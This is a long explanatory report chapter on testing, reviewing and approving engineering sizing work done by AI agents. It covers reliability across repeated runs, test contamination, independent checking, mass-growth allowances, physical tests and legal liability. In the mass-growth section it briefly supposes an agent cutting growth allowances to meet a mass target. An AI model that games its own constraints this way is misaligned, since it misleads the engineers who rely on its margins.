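Even in a mixed test, repeated runs of the same case can add little evidence. If an agent passes 100 cases three times each, the formula gives a lower limit of 99 per cent when all 300 runs are treated as independent. If the three runs on a case always agree, the repeats add no evidence and the limit is 97 per cent, the same as for 100 runs.

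Real agents fall between these extremes. When Momeni and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 design tasks, its average score hardly changed, but its results on some tasks varied considerably and it failed others every time. On one kind of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right in all three attempts.

Known answers can also leak into a model's training data. The Florida bridge would make a good test case because investigators published the forces and the missing steel, but for the same reason a model may have learned the answer. An agent with web access could look it up. Changing the span and the loads makes the published answer wrong, so only an agent that does the calculation will pass. Yang and Wang generate new problems by drawing fresh values from set ranges. Jiang and colleagues keep 372 tasks separate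 to protect them from contamination.

A team can contaminate its own test as well. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions after each failure until it passes every test case, the result shows mainly that the instructions fit those cases. The team should therefore hide some cases from the people who develop the agent.

### Why these percentages are not failure rates per flight hour

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Converting an agent's error rate into the same unit gives a meaningless result. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of sizing a tank wrongly, and a fleet of 200 aircraft will each fly 2,500 hours a year for 20 years, or 10 million flight hours in total. Dividing 1 per cent by 10 million gives one in a billion, so the agent seems to meet the target.

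But a design error is present in every aircraft built to that design, rather than occurring at random during flight. So there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 200 aircraft has the weak tank and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Doubling the fleet's flying hours would halve the calculated rate but expose more people to the weak tank.

To estimate the risk in flight, engineers would also need the probability that the error is unconservative, that every later check misses it, and that the load on the tank then exceeds its strength. An agent test measures only the first of these probabilities. Testing alone also could not demonstrate aviation's figure, because showing a failure rate of one in a billion per run would take about 3 billion consecutive passes.

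### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did customer-service tasks and general research with web pages and files. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, made some tool calls fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to these changes, predictability of failures, and safety.

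The consistency score for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that passes all five runs scores 1, and one that passes three of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose much more. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many gave worse results when the researchers reworded a request. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

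The findings on confidence matter most for sizing. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate than that of earlier models. But on the research tasks, recent models were no better than earlier ones at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. A team relies on this ability if it sends an engineer only the results an agent marks as doubtful. Neither benchmark involved engineering design, and each used a single software set-up, so a team needs to test this ability on its own cases.

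Tests often find that newer models are much more likely to succeed at a task once than to succeed every time they try it. The table compares 25 mechanics problems from Yang and Wang with office work in *CoworkerBench*, programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) and business workflows in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026).

| Test | Model | Runs per task | Right at least once | Right every time |
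|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Yang and Wang | GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 24 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |

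Claude Opus 5.5 solved more of the programming tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved on every attempt. The better choice depends on whether the team can recognise a correct answer. If a solver can reliably check each attempt, several varied attempts are useful. If nobody can tell which of five wall thicknesses is right, consistency matters more, although an agent can give the same wrong answer every time.

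The gap can be small. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of software calls, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, while the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, fell by 26.3 points. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on the mechanics problems is also encouraging, although even 25 different problems without a failure give a lower limit of only 89 per cent on the success rate.

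### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and written procedures that was tested. If any of these changes, the team has to repeat the evaluation, as Pradas Gómez and colleagues advise. The team also has to restart the count of passes from zero, because 299 passes by the old combination are not evidence about the new one.

Yang and Wang changed the reply form to let models mark a problem as "flawed" if they named and explained the defect. Sonnet 5.5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 27, but solved only 25 of the valid ones, down from 29. Testing only the impossible problems would have made the new form look like a clear improvement.

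Performance can also shift when the team has changed nothing. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a new round that began about a day after the first. The prompts, the software and the reported model name were the same. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had altered the model or whether its answers vary more than the first three runs suggested. A team that uses a vendor's hosted model should therefore also retest at regular intervals, even if the vendor has announced no update.

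In a ten-year aircraft programme, the vendor will probably retire the model more than once. Suppose the team runs each of 300 test cases ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs. In the design tasks of Momeni and colleagues, using the model cost about $5 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol and $37 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting simulation. At those prices, the test would cost between $15,000 and $111,000. Each task took about two hours, so the test would take five days with 50 runs at a time. If the team had to replace the model every year and repeat the test each time, all ten tests would cost between $150,000 and $1.1 million. Simple sizing tasks should cost less than these design tasks.

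Experts' time may cost more than the computing. If 2 per cent of the runs fail, someone has to investigate 60 failures, which takes three working weeks at two hours each. Correcting the instructions afterwards counts as a change, so it requires another test. The team can limit the expense by running a small set of difficult cases first and starting the full test only if the new model passes them.

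A company can avoid forced replacements by running an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep, on its own computers. It would then have to maintain the system for ten years and either forgo the improvements in newer models or pay for a retest each time it adopts one.

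## Checking and approving a particular design

A test record shows how often an agent is right, but an agent that is right 99 times in 100 gives no sign of which design is the hundredth. Somebody therefore has to check each important design before approving it. A sensible order is:

1. Requirements and load cases: does the calculation use the current requirements and cover every situation the part must survive?
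2. Units and dimensions: does each formula give the right kind of quantity?
3. The source of each constant: where does the value come from, and does it apply to this part in these conditions?
4. A hand estimate: what does a simple formula give, worked out before the reviewer looks at the agent's figure?
5. Existing vehicles: is the result close to that of similar machines, and if not, why?
6. A second method with separately sourced inputs: does a different calculation agree?
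7. Sensitivity: how far does the result move if the weakest assumption is wrong?
8. Margins: how much strength, mass or power is left over?

A team checks the requirements first, because a missing load case undermines every later check, and the margins last, because a margin means little until the load is right. For a simple part, the first five checks may take less than an hour. The sixth can take days, so the team may reserve it for parts whose failure would be expensive or dangerous.

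### A landing-gear leg with a planted error

Suppose an agent sizes the main landing gear of a light aircraft that lands at a mass of 1,500 kg and sinks at up to 3 m/s. Each of the two main legs is a steel spring that bends when its wheel touches the ground. The agent has to work out how far each wheel must travel to keep the force on its leg from exceeding 20 kN.

The wings still carry the aircraft's weight at touchdown, so the legs only have to absorb the energy of the downward motion. This is ½ × 1,500 × 3² = 6,750 joules, or 3,375 joules per leg. A leg absorbs an amount of energy equal to its average force times its travel. Engineers write the average force as the peak force times an efficiency, which gives:

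travel = energy / (efficiency × peak force)

The agent takes an efficiency of 0.80 from a textbook and calculates a travel of 0.211 m. That value is right for shock absorbers that push oil through a small hole against compressed gas, because they hold the force near its peak for most of the travel. This leg acts as a plain spring, so the force rises steadily from zero and averages half its peak. The efficiency is therefore 0.50, and the leg needs 0.338 m of travel.

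A spring built to the agent's figure would reach 20 kN after 0.211 m, with more than a third of the energy still to absorb. It would keep bending to 0.267 m, where the force would be 25.3 kN. A leg designed to break at 30 kN, for a safety factor of 1.5, would have a true factor of 1.19. The aircraft's belly would also come 56 mm closer to the ground than planned.

| Check | Result for the leg | Finds the error? |
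|---|---|---|
| Requirements and load cases | Mass, descent speed and force limit match the request | No |
| Units and dimensions | Joules divided by newtons give metres | No |
| Source of each constant | The textbook does give 0.80 | Only if the reviewer reads what kind of leg it applies to |
| Hand estimate | A perfect absorber needs 0.169 m, so 0.211 m is plausible | No |
| Existing vehicles | The company's similar aircraft have 0.18 to 0.25 m | No |
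| Second method | The peak force is 25.3 kN | Yes |
| Sensitivity | An efficiency of 0.70 would require 0.241 m | No, but it shows that the efficiency matters |
| Margins | 30 kN divided by 20 kN is 1.5 | No |

The unit check does not reveal the error because an efficiency has no unit. The hand estimate assumes a constant force of 20 kN, so it gives only a lower limit on the travel. It would have exposed a travel of 0.1 m, but not one of 0.211 m. The comparison with the company's earlier aircraft does not reveal the error either because, in this invented case, those aircraft all have oil-and-gas legs.

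For the second method, the reviewer takes the spring's stiffness k from the drawing (94.8 kN per metre) and the mass m on each leg from the weight record (750 kg). A spring stops the mass when it has stored all the energy of the downward motion, so the peak force is:

F = V × √(k × m) = 3 × √(94,800 × 750) = 25,300 N

This calculation reveals the error because it doesn't use an efficiency. A reviewer who typed the agent's formula into a different program, with 0.80 still in it, would have got 0.211 m again.

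When two methods disagree, the reviewer has to find out why. Averaging the two forces here would give about 22.7 kN, which is wrong by any method. The remedy is a softer spring with 0.338 m of travel, which may require a longer leg, so the team has to recheck the ground clearance and the mass. The descent speed is then the main assumption to check, because a landing 10 per cent faster raises the peak force by 10 per cent.

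### Why a second agent on the same model is not independent

A team might ask another agent to review the leg. A reviewer that runs on the same model can catch errors that vary from run to run, such as a dropped digit. It is much less likely to catch a mistaken association that both agents learned in training, such as an efficiency of 0.80 for any landing gear. If it reads the first agent's report, it also starts with 0.80 in its context window.

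The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance *Calculation models* applies this reasoning to roads and bridges. The UK's design manual requires the checker to be independent of the designer in people, process and tools for the more demanding categories of check. Under the guidance, the designer should record which language model contributed to the design, and the checker should not use that model or anything built on it. Companies have to find out which models their own tools run on, because many tools are wrappers around the same few commercial models.

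For simpler structures, the Institution of Structural Engineers strongly discourages checks by a language model without human review. In 2025 it judged the models to be poor at arithmetic, but that judgment is out of date for agents that call tested programs. Its advice on shared blind spots remains more relevant, because copies of a more accurate model still share its remaining errors.

Checking a design with another developer's model helps only partly, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Using a different program is also not enough if the reviewer leaves out the part that fails, as happened with the joints of the Florida bridge. The strongest check replaces the person, the method and the source of every important input, as far as possible.

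### Long printouts, wrong models and wrong data

Building professionals report safety concerns in confidence to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), which publishes them anonymously. Several of these reports describe designs that were made with conventional software and contained errors that these checks should find.

In one case, a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check garden-scale retaining walls 1.2 m high. The designer, who had no engineering qualification, had supplied more than 40 pages of computer output, but it did not show that the walls would stay upright. The engineer concluded that the walls could overturn and would probably have to come down.

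A hand estimate for such a wall takes three lines. The soil's pressure grows with depth, so its overturning effect grows with the cube of the height:

overturning moment = K × γ × h³ / 6

Here h is the height, γ the weight of the soil per cubic metre, and K the fraction of that weight that acts sideways. With typical values of γ = 18 kN per cubic metre and K = one third, a 1.2 m wall has to resist about 1.7 kN·m for each metre of its length. A plain concrete wall 0.2 m thick, with no wider base, weighs about 5.8 kN per metre and resists only 0.58 kN·m, so it would tip over. The bending moment increases with the cube of the height, so raising the retained soil from 1.1 to 1.2 m increases it by 30 per cent, as CROSS warns.

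In a second case, a floor slab in a large house had to carry a masonry wall. The designers modelled the wall as concrete. When they moved the slab into another program, the software turned the wall into a very stiff beam as deep as the wall was high. In the model, this beam carried much of the load, so the program calculated too little steel for the slab. According to CROSS, the finished slab had around 50 per cent of the steel it needed, while *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) gives the figure as less than half.

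The error came to light when the wall cracked. Builders propped up the slab and later installed a heavy steel beam beneath the wall. According to Livesey, who runs the scheme's operations, nobody had made a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model. CROSS adds that a quick look at the stresses in the wall would have exposed the error, because masonry could not have carried them. An agent that exports a model from one program to another could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer who looks only at the slab would miss it.

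In the third case, described in CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026), an engineer found a steel section with wrong properties in a program's own database. Two people who use that program will get the same wrong answer. The reviewer therefore has to take the properties of the most important sections from another source, such as the steelmaker's tables.

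Printed sources can be wrong too. CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026) raises concerns about a worked example in published guidance. An agent that follows such an example can cite it accurately and pass the source check. This is another reason to use a second method on critical parts, even when every input has a good reference.

### How well engineers find errors

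All these checks depend on people, and experienced engineers miss many mistakes. In the best experiment on this question, Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, gave 54 engineers at Draper Laboratory in the United States a simulation of a small catapult. The engineers, who had a median of 12 years' experience, had to adjust seven settings, such as the launch angle and the number of rubber bands, to make the ball land as close as possible to a target.

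The researchers had deliberately swapped the masses of the magnesium and aluminium arms in the simulation, so changing the arm moved the ball in the wrong direction. They did not tell the engineers about this mistake, and asked them to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them.

Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time. The others followed a standard statistical plan in which any two trials differed in four of the seven settings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the results had seemed reasonable.

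| Procedure | Engineers who identified the mistake |
|---|---|
| One setting changed at a time | 14 of 27 |
| Several settings changed at once | 1 of 27 |

An engineer can predict which way one change should move the result and notice when it moves the other way, but the combined effect of four changes is hard to work out mentally, so almost any result looks possible. Engineers who understood the physics better found the mistake more often, but the procedure made a larger difference.

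The engineers were trying to improve a design and had no warning of an error, so a reviewer who is looking for one should do better. Still, the result is a strong argument against judging an agent's work only by its final design. Agents and optimisers tend to change many inputs between candidates, and 26 of 27 engineers missed the mistake under that condition. A reviewer can ask for a few extra runs that each change one input, and write down which way the answer should move before seeing the results. In the landing-gear example, replacing the oil-and-gas absorber with a plain spring should give a longer travel. If the agent's answer stays at 0.211 m, its calculation does not take the type of leg into account.

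Hanson (2021) interviewed 35 structural engineers about how they catch mistakes and, in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, recommends that training focus on comparing results. According to Hanson's *Blinded by the Byte*, the engineers described 71 errors, and nearly a fifth of these were found only in the field, where they cost most to fix. This count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. When asked to pick the most reasonable answer, practising engineers chose correctly almost twice as often as students taught in the usual way. Students trained to evaluate results closed much of the gap, so people can learn at least part of this skill without years of practice.

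Reviewers of automated work also face automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports Wharton research in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time and felt more confident than people who worked without AI. The participants were not engineers checking designs, so the percentage may not apply to design review.

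*Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that people's existing attitude to AI was the best predictor of whether they caught its errors. It also found that people let more mistakes through when correcting a suggestion took more work. A company that requires a long form to reject an agent's result but a single click to accept it should expect its reviewers to miss more errors too.

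There is still little direct evidence on engineers who review an agent's sizing work. *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026), which tests students on wrong answers from GPT-5.1, describes a similar gap in the research on students. Surveys are a poor substitute because they rely on engineers' own accounts of how they check, and the catapult engineers might also have described themselves as careful. In Omni Calculator's survey, *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89 per cent of engineers said they verify every AI result, but only 52 per cent said they use rough hand calculations to do so.

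### Tired reviewers and lost skills

Pradas Gómez and colleagues, whose agent processed the engine loads at GKN, worry about how supervising agents affects the people who do it. In software engineering, they write, agents have taken over the small problems that people enjoyed solving and reduced their contact with colleagues. People can be left with a "hollow supervision role" that is more intense and exhausts them. They leave open whether the same will happen in engineering.

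Research on design tools warns that engineers may lose skills they used to build up through routine work. For example, a reviewer who has never sized a landing-gear leg by hand may not know that springs and oil-filled absorbers have different efficiencies. The same research describes a rebound effect, in which tools that shortened development led companies to design more complex products that took about as long to develop as the old ones. If this happens with agents, reviewers will have to check more complex designs without having more time to do it.

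In reply, Pradas Gómez and colleagues distinguish dexterity from judgement. They argue that little is lost if an agent takes over dexterity with file formats and software commands, as long as engineers can still judge whether a result makes physical sense. They cite the second GKN engineer as evidence that engineers can learn by supervising an agent. This engineer worked one step at a time and came to understand the task while the agent handled the details.

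One person's experience is weak evidence, and nobody tested what the engineer could do afterwards without the agent. But the idea is consistent with the catapult experiment, in which people noticed more when they saw one change at a time. Step-by-step work is slower, so a company under deadline pressure will be tempted to drop it. The reviewer could instead make the hand estimate before opening the agent's report, which takes less time, keeps the reviewer in practice, and prevents the agent's number from influencing the estimate.

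### Allowances for mass growth

A mass margin needs its own check because aircraft nearly always gain weight during development. Engineers therefore add a mass-growth allowance to each estimate to cover items not yet drawn but certain to appear, such as brackets, wiring and sealant. The margin is the mass limit minus the total estimated mass, including allowances.

The allowance depends on how well the team knows the part. The percentages in this example are illustrative, and the estimates add up to the empty mass of the 5,000 kg aircraft used earlier.

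| Part of the empty aircraft | Current estimate | Allowance | Expected final mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure sized with simple formulas | 1,500 kg | 15% | 1,725 kg |
| Systems with finished drawings | 800 kg | 5% | 840 kg |
| Equipment already weighed | 450 kg | 0% | 450 kg |
| Total | 2,750 kg | | 3,015 kg |

If the empty aircraft may weigh at most 3,100 kg, the margin is 85 kg. An agent that subtracts the current estimate from the limit will report 350 kg instead, and another team may then use mass the aircraft will need. As the design matures, the estimates should rise and the allowances shrink, so that the expected total stays about the same. If the total keeps climbing, the allowances were too small.

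An agent can also count mass growth twice. An empty-mass fraction taken from data on finished aircraft already includes their mass growth. Adding another 10 per cent to the empty mass raises the fraction from 0.55 to 0.605, and the mass equation then gives a take-off mass of 6,897 kg instead of 5,000 kg. The reviewer therefore has to check whether each mass came from a parts list or from data on finished vehicles. Growth allowances should also be among the limits that an agent cannot edit, since cutting them is the easiest way to meet a mass target.

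### What physical tests catch

A physical test can find errors that every reviewer has missed, because the part responds to the real load whatever the calculation assumed. Dropping the landing-gear leg from 0.46 m makes the wheel hit the ground at 3 m/s. With the right mass on the rig and a force to replace the wing's lift, the test would measure a peak load of about 25 kN and make the wrong efficiency obvious, but only after the company had paid for the leg.

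Even very good calculations benefit from a physical test, as the Airbus A380 shows. In 2006, engineers in Toulouse bent the wings of a full-size test airframe towards the required ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. A wing broke between its two engines at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the highest service load, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*. Alain Garcia, the head of engineering at Airbus, said the result was within 3 per cent of the target and showed how accurate the computer model was.

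The model had predicted that the wing would only just pass. Garcia explained that the wing had "no margin at ultimate load" after a programme to save weight. When the margin is smaller than the model's error, engineers cannot use even an excellent model to determine whether the part will pass. An agent that minimises mass until the calculated margin reaches zero will create this problem in every part it sizes.

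Airbus at first expected to make essentially no changes to production aircraft. Kingsley-Jones later reported that Airbus was fitting a strengthening package to the wings and working on a permanent redesign. The reinforcing strips and their bolts added 30 kg to aircraft whose wings were already built, according to *A380 modification because of the test results*, which reproduces a trade-press report. Flight International reported that the co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company ruled out repeating the test. Airbus instead used the break to correct its model, then used the model to show that the strengthened wing was adequate. EASA accepted this approach.

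A static test of this kind applies loads that engineers have calculated, so a wing can pass it even if they underestimated the loads it will meet in service. The reviewer therefore has to check the loads separately.

Repeated loads need a different test, the fatigue test, in which engineers apply the loads of many flights to a full-size airframe and look for cracks. EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1* describes cracks that this test revealed in the A380's front spar, the beam along the front of the wing. They started at the bolt holes of a reinforcing strap that Airbus had fitted to some aircraft during production. EASA's *AD 2013-0266R1* describes fatigue cracks in another wing fitting, caused by high local stress. A first-order calculation treats the wing as a simple beam, so it does not include bolt holes or local stresses of this kind.

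### Titan: tests that contradicted the calculation

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. OceanGate, which built and operated it, had made the hull from a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) records large differences between what the company's analyses predicted and what its scale models could survive.

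| Hull design | Calculated implosion depth | Result for one-third scale models |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| Second | About 7,500 m | One imploded at 2,800 m; testers stopped another at 2,500 m, when it was about to fail |

The calculations assumed perfect shapes and perfectly aligned fibres, but the second pair of models had wrinkles in the carbon fibre. OceanGate changed the manufacturing process to reduce the wrinkles and went straight to a full-size hull. It never tested a hull made this way to failure, at any scale, so it never learned how strong the design was or how it would fail. Investigators later found wrinkles in material trimmed from the final hull, and gaps in the glue between its layers.

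The finished hull did pass a pressure test to 4,200 m, only about 9 per cent deeper than the 3,840 m dive to the Titanic. But one successful test gives little information about wear over many dives. Titan reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. At the end of its 80th dive, people heard a loud bang, and the strain gauges, which measured hull deformation, recorded a sudden change.

OceanGate plotted the strain on Titan's hull against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted the same data against depth, it saw that the hull had responded differently near the surface after dive 80. It concluded that layers of the cylinder had probably separated. Titan imploded on dive 88 at 3,363 m, a depth it had passed many times.

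If an aircraft's calculated strength were almost three times its tested strength, its maker would have to satisfy the authority before carrying passengers, but Titan faced no such requirement. OceanGate planned to have Titan approved by a classification society, an organisation that checks vessels against published rules, but dropped the plan in 2018. No country registered or inspected the vessel. After an employee found a crack in the first hull, OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to approve the expeditions planned for 2019, and lost the job shortly afterwards. The US Coast Guard's board of inquiry called the disaster preventable and blamed an "inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection process", according to Dawn's *US Coast Guard says Titan submersible’s design a primary factor in implosion*.

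OceanGate already had both the calculated and the tested depths. An agent with those records could have compared them in seconds, but the company lacked an approver with the power to stop the dives.

### Where nobody can test to failure

Aircraft makers can test a wing until it breaks because they will build many more to nearly the same drawings. A bridge, dam or large building is usually the only one of its kind, so a test to failure would destroy the product. Engineers can park loaded lorries on a finished bridge, but they normally stop near the traffic load it will carry, which leaves most of the safety factor untested. They can also test samples and single joints. The builder of Sleipner A tested full-scale wall sections, but only after the platform had sunk.

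Marine, nuclear and spacecraft engineers face a similar limit. A ship's sea trials are unlikely to include the worst wave it must survive. A reactor's owner can test the pumps and valves of the emergency cooling system, but will not break a main pipe at full power to check whether the coolant flow is sufficient. Spacecraft engineers can shake and heat a lander on the ground, but it usually makes its first complete landing during the mission.

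Designs in these fields depend more heavily on the calculation, so the second method and the separately sourced inputs have to catch the kind of errors that a wing test would catch in an airliner. The slab in the CROSS report was not tested at full scale before it had to support the wall in the finished house.

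## Who answers when the design fails

Suppose the hot titanium tank enters service with its wall too thin. A supplier designed and built it for a European aircraft company, using an AI agent that used the alloy's room-temperature strength and calculated a wall thickness of 2.56 mm instead of 3.63 mm. One of the supplier's engineers signed the calculation after 15 minutes. An engineer at the aircraft company then verified it against the same materials file, and the tank passed a cold pressure test. Over two years of hot flights the wall stretches, and then it splits on the ground, injuring two mechanics and wrecking the aircraft.

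The supplier bought the agent from a software integrator, which had built it on a model rented from a large developer. The aircraft company appears twice in the table because it both holds the design approval and sells the aircraft. The agent is not in the table because it has no legal duties and no money or licence to lose.

| Party | Duty | Likely claim or sanction | Main defence | Evidence that would decide it |
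|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who signed | Check with reasonable care | Negligence claim, discipline or dismissal | Had no access to the right data, or no time | The engineer's own calculation, workload and objections |
| Employer (the supplier) | Competent staff, enough time, a sound tank | Compensation for the mechanics | The aircraft company specified the tank wrongly | The temperature in the specification |
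| Approved design organisation | Independent verification of compliance | Limits on its approval, or its loss | Followed its approved procedures | Where the verifier got the strength value |
| Manufacturer of the aircraft | Sell a safe product | Compensation for the mechanics | The defect arose later, for example in a repair | The measured wall of the broken tank |
| Regulator | Oversee the applicant's work | Public inquiry, rarely damages | Free to choose what to examine | The certification file |
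| Software integrator | Deliver an agent that works as described | Contract or product claim | The customer skipped the required review | Sales material, test results and logs |
| Model developer | Deliver the model as described | Contract or product claim | General-purpose model with clear warnings | The model version and known faults |

### The engineer and the seal

An engineer is negligent if they take less care than a competent engineer would in the same situation and somebody is harmed as a result. A court would ask other engineers whether they would have looked up the strength at 400 °C. They would almost certainly say yes, so the engineer would have a weak defence if they argued that the agent chose the value. They would have a better defence if the specification had left out the temperature, or if a manager had refused their request for more time.

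Injured people usually sue the company rather than the engineer, because the company is liable for its employees' negligence and carries insurance. The engineer is more at risk of dismissal, professional discipline and, after a death, a criminal investigation.

US states license engineers who offer their services to the public. A licensed engineer takes responsibility for plans by sealing them, and may seal only work they were in responsible charge of. Under North Carolina's rule, as summarised by the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), the engineer must have direct control of the work, full professional knowledge of it, and the authority to change or reject it while it is under way. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. For the tank, an inspector could ask the engineer why the calculation used 880 MPa.

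The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied the idea to AI in an ethics opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In its imagined case, a licensed environmental engineer has lost the mentor who used to review their work. The engineer uses new AI tools to draft both a report on a contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. They check the report thoroughly but give the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

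NSPE's ethics board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because the engineer had checked the facts but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board accepted the use of AI to draft the plans in principle, but found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without having been in responsible charge.

NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing finished documents without taking part in their development does not qualify. By that standard, the engineer who signed the tank calculation would have been at fault even if the wall had been thick enough. The board compares an AI tool to an engineering intern. The engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts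 the result only after understanding it.

An agent is harder to direct in this way than a fixed program. *Evaluation of Different Large Language Model Agent Frameworks for Design Engineering Tasks* (Pradas Gómez, Panarotto and Isaksson, 2024) distinguishes an agent from a chain, in which the user fixes the steps and the model carries out each one. An engineer can tell an agent to follow a procedure, but nothing guarantees that it will. An engineer who approves the agent's plan and checks its inputs before the solver runs has a much better claim to responsible charge than one who only reads the final report.

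The board is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it concludes that the AI contributed enough to warrant telling the client, but in its formal conclusion it finds no duty to do so unless the contract requires it. NSPE's opinions are also advisory and based on hypothetical cases, and only a state licensing board can take away a licence.

Most aerospace engineers have no licence that a board could revoke. Many states exempt employees who design their own company's products, under what is known as the industrial exemption. Florida's licensing law, for example, exempts full-time employees of a company that is not an engineering firm if they work only on its manufactured products. Supporters argue that the manufacturer already answers for the product and that federal certification covers the aircraft. NSPE opposes such exemptions, and the tank example shows why. If the tank's designer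 worked in a Florida factory, no licensing board would ask whether they had controlled the calculation, though the board could ask if the same person designed a pressure vessel for a client as a consultant.

Consulting industry trade bodies do not expect AI to change the engineer's responsibility. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute's report for US engineering firms, concludes that the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions regardless of how the project uses AI.

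### Aviation's duties on organisations

European aviation law relies less on an individual's signature. Under Part 21, the EU regulation on initial airworthiness, a company that designs an airliner needs a design organisation approval from EASA. To get one, it must have a system for controlling its design work, including an independent function that verifies its demonstration of compliance. Under EASA's guidance, the verifier must not have created the compliance data. The company then declares to EASA that the design complies.

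In the tank case, the aircraft company met the rule on who does the checking, but its verifier used the supplier's materials file. The guidance allows verifiers to work alongside the people who prepare the data, so sharing a file is not automatically a breach. An investigator would look at the company's own procedures. If those procedures required a separate source for critical material values, the verifier broke them; otherwise, the fault lies in the system that EASA approved.

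The aircraft company keeps the duty even if it buys the tank from a supplier. Part 21 requires the approved organisation to show how it ensures that its partners' and subcontractors' work is acceptable. The aircraft company therefore needs to know whether the supplier used an agent and what checks followed.

After the accident, the company must report the unsafe condition to EASA within 72 hours of identifying it. EASA can order inspections of every similar aircraft and limit, suspend or revoke the company's approval. At EASA's request, the European Commission can fine a certificate holder up to 4 per cent of its annual turnover for a negligent or deliberate breach.

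In the United States, the applicant must likewise show that its design complies, and the FAA may delegate part of the examination. It appoints individual engineers as designated engineering representatives, who can approve certain technical data on its behalf. It also authorises companies, including Boeing, to run units of their own employees that do this work. These employees answer to both the manufacturer, which pays them, and the FAA, for which they act.

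After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress made it unlawful for a company's managers to interfere with the members of such a unit and set civil penalties for those who do. The FAA can also withdraw an individual's designation. Unlike the loss of a state licence, this sanction can apply to an engineer in the aircraft industry, but only one who holds a designation. The engineer who signed the tank calculation at the supplier probably would not hold one.

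A regulator that missed the thin wall would face public questions but would seldom have to pay damages. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families and an airline sued over a fire that started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707. They argued that the FAA had negligently certified the aircraft without checking that the waste bin met the fire rules. The Supreme Court held that nobody could claim damages for the agency's choice to spot-check manufacturers' work, because it was a policy decision. EASA can in principle be liable for damage it causes, but EU law generally requires the claimant to prove a sufficiently serious breach.

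### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not anyone was careless, so the injured mechanics do not have to show which engineer made the mistake. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical tanks can fall under different rules.

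The mechanics have to prove that the tank was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The court must presume a defect if the tank did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A wall with a true safety factor of 1.06, where the rules require 1.5, would be strong evidence. The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of the defect, as injuries from a burst tank are. The companies can try to rebut either presumption.

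The aircraft company and the supplier can each be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can then seek a share from the other. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the aircraft company's design or instructions. It has a good defence if the specification gave the tank's temperature as 20 °C, but none if the specification gave 400 °C, because the agent then had the right temperature and the supplier still used the wrong strength.

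Manufacturers may also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove this defence. It would not protect a company that trusted an agent's number for the tank and did not know it was wrong, because engineers have long known that titanium alloys weaken when hot.

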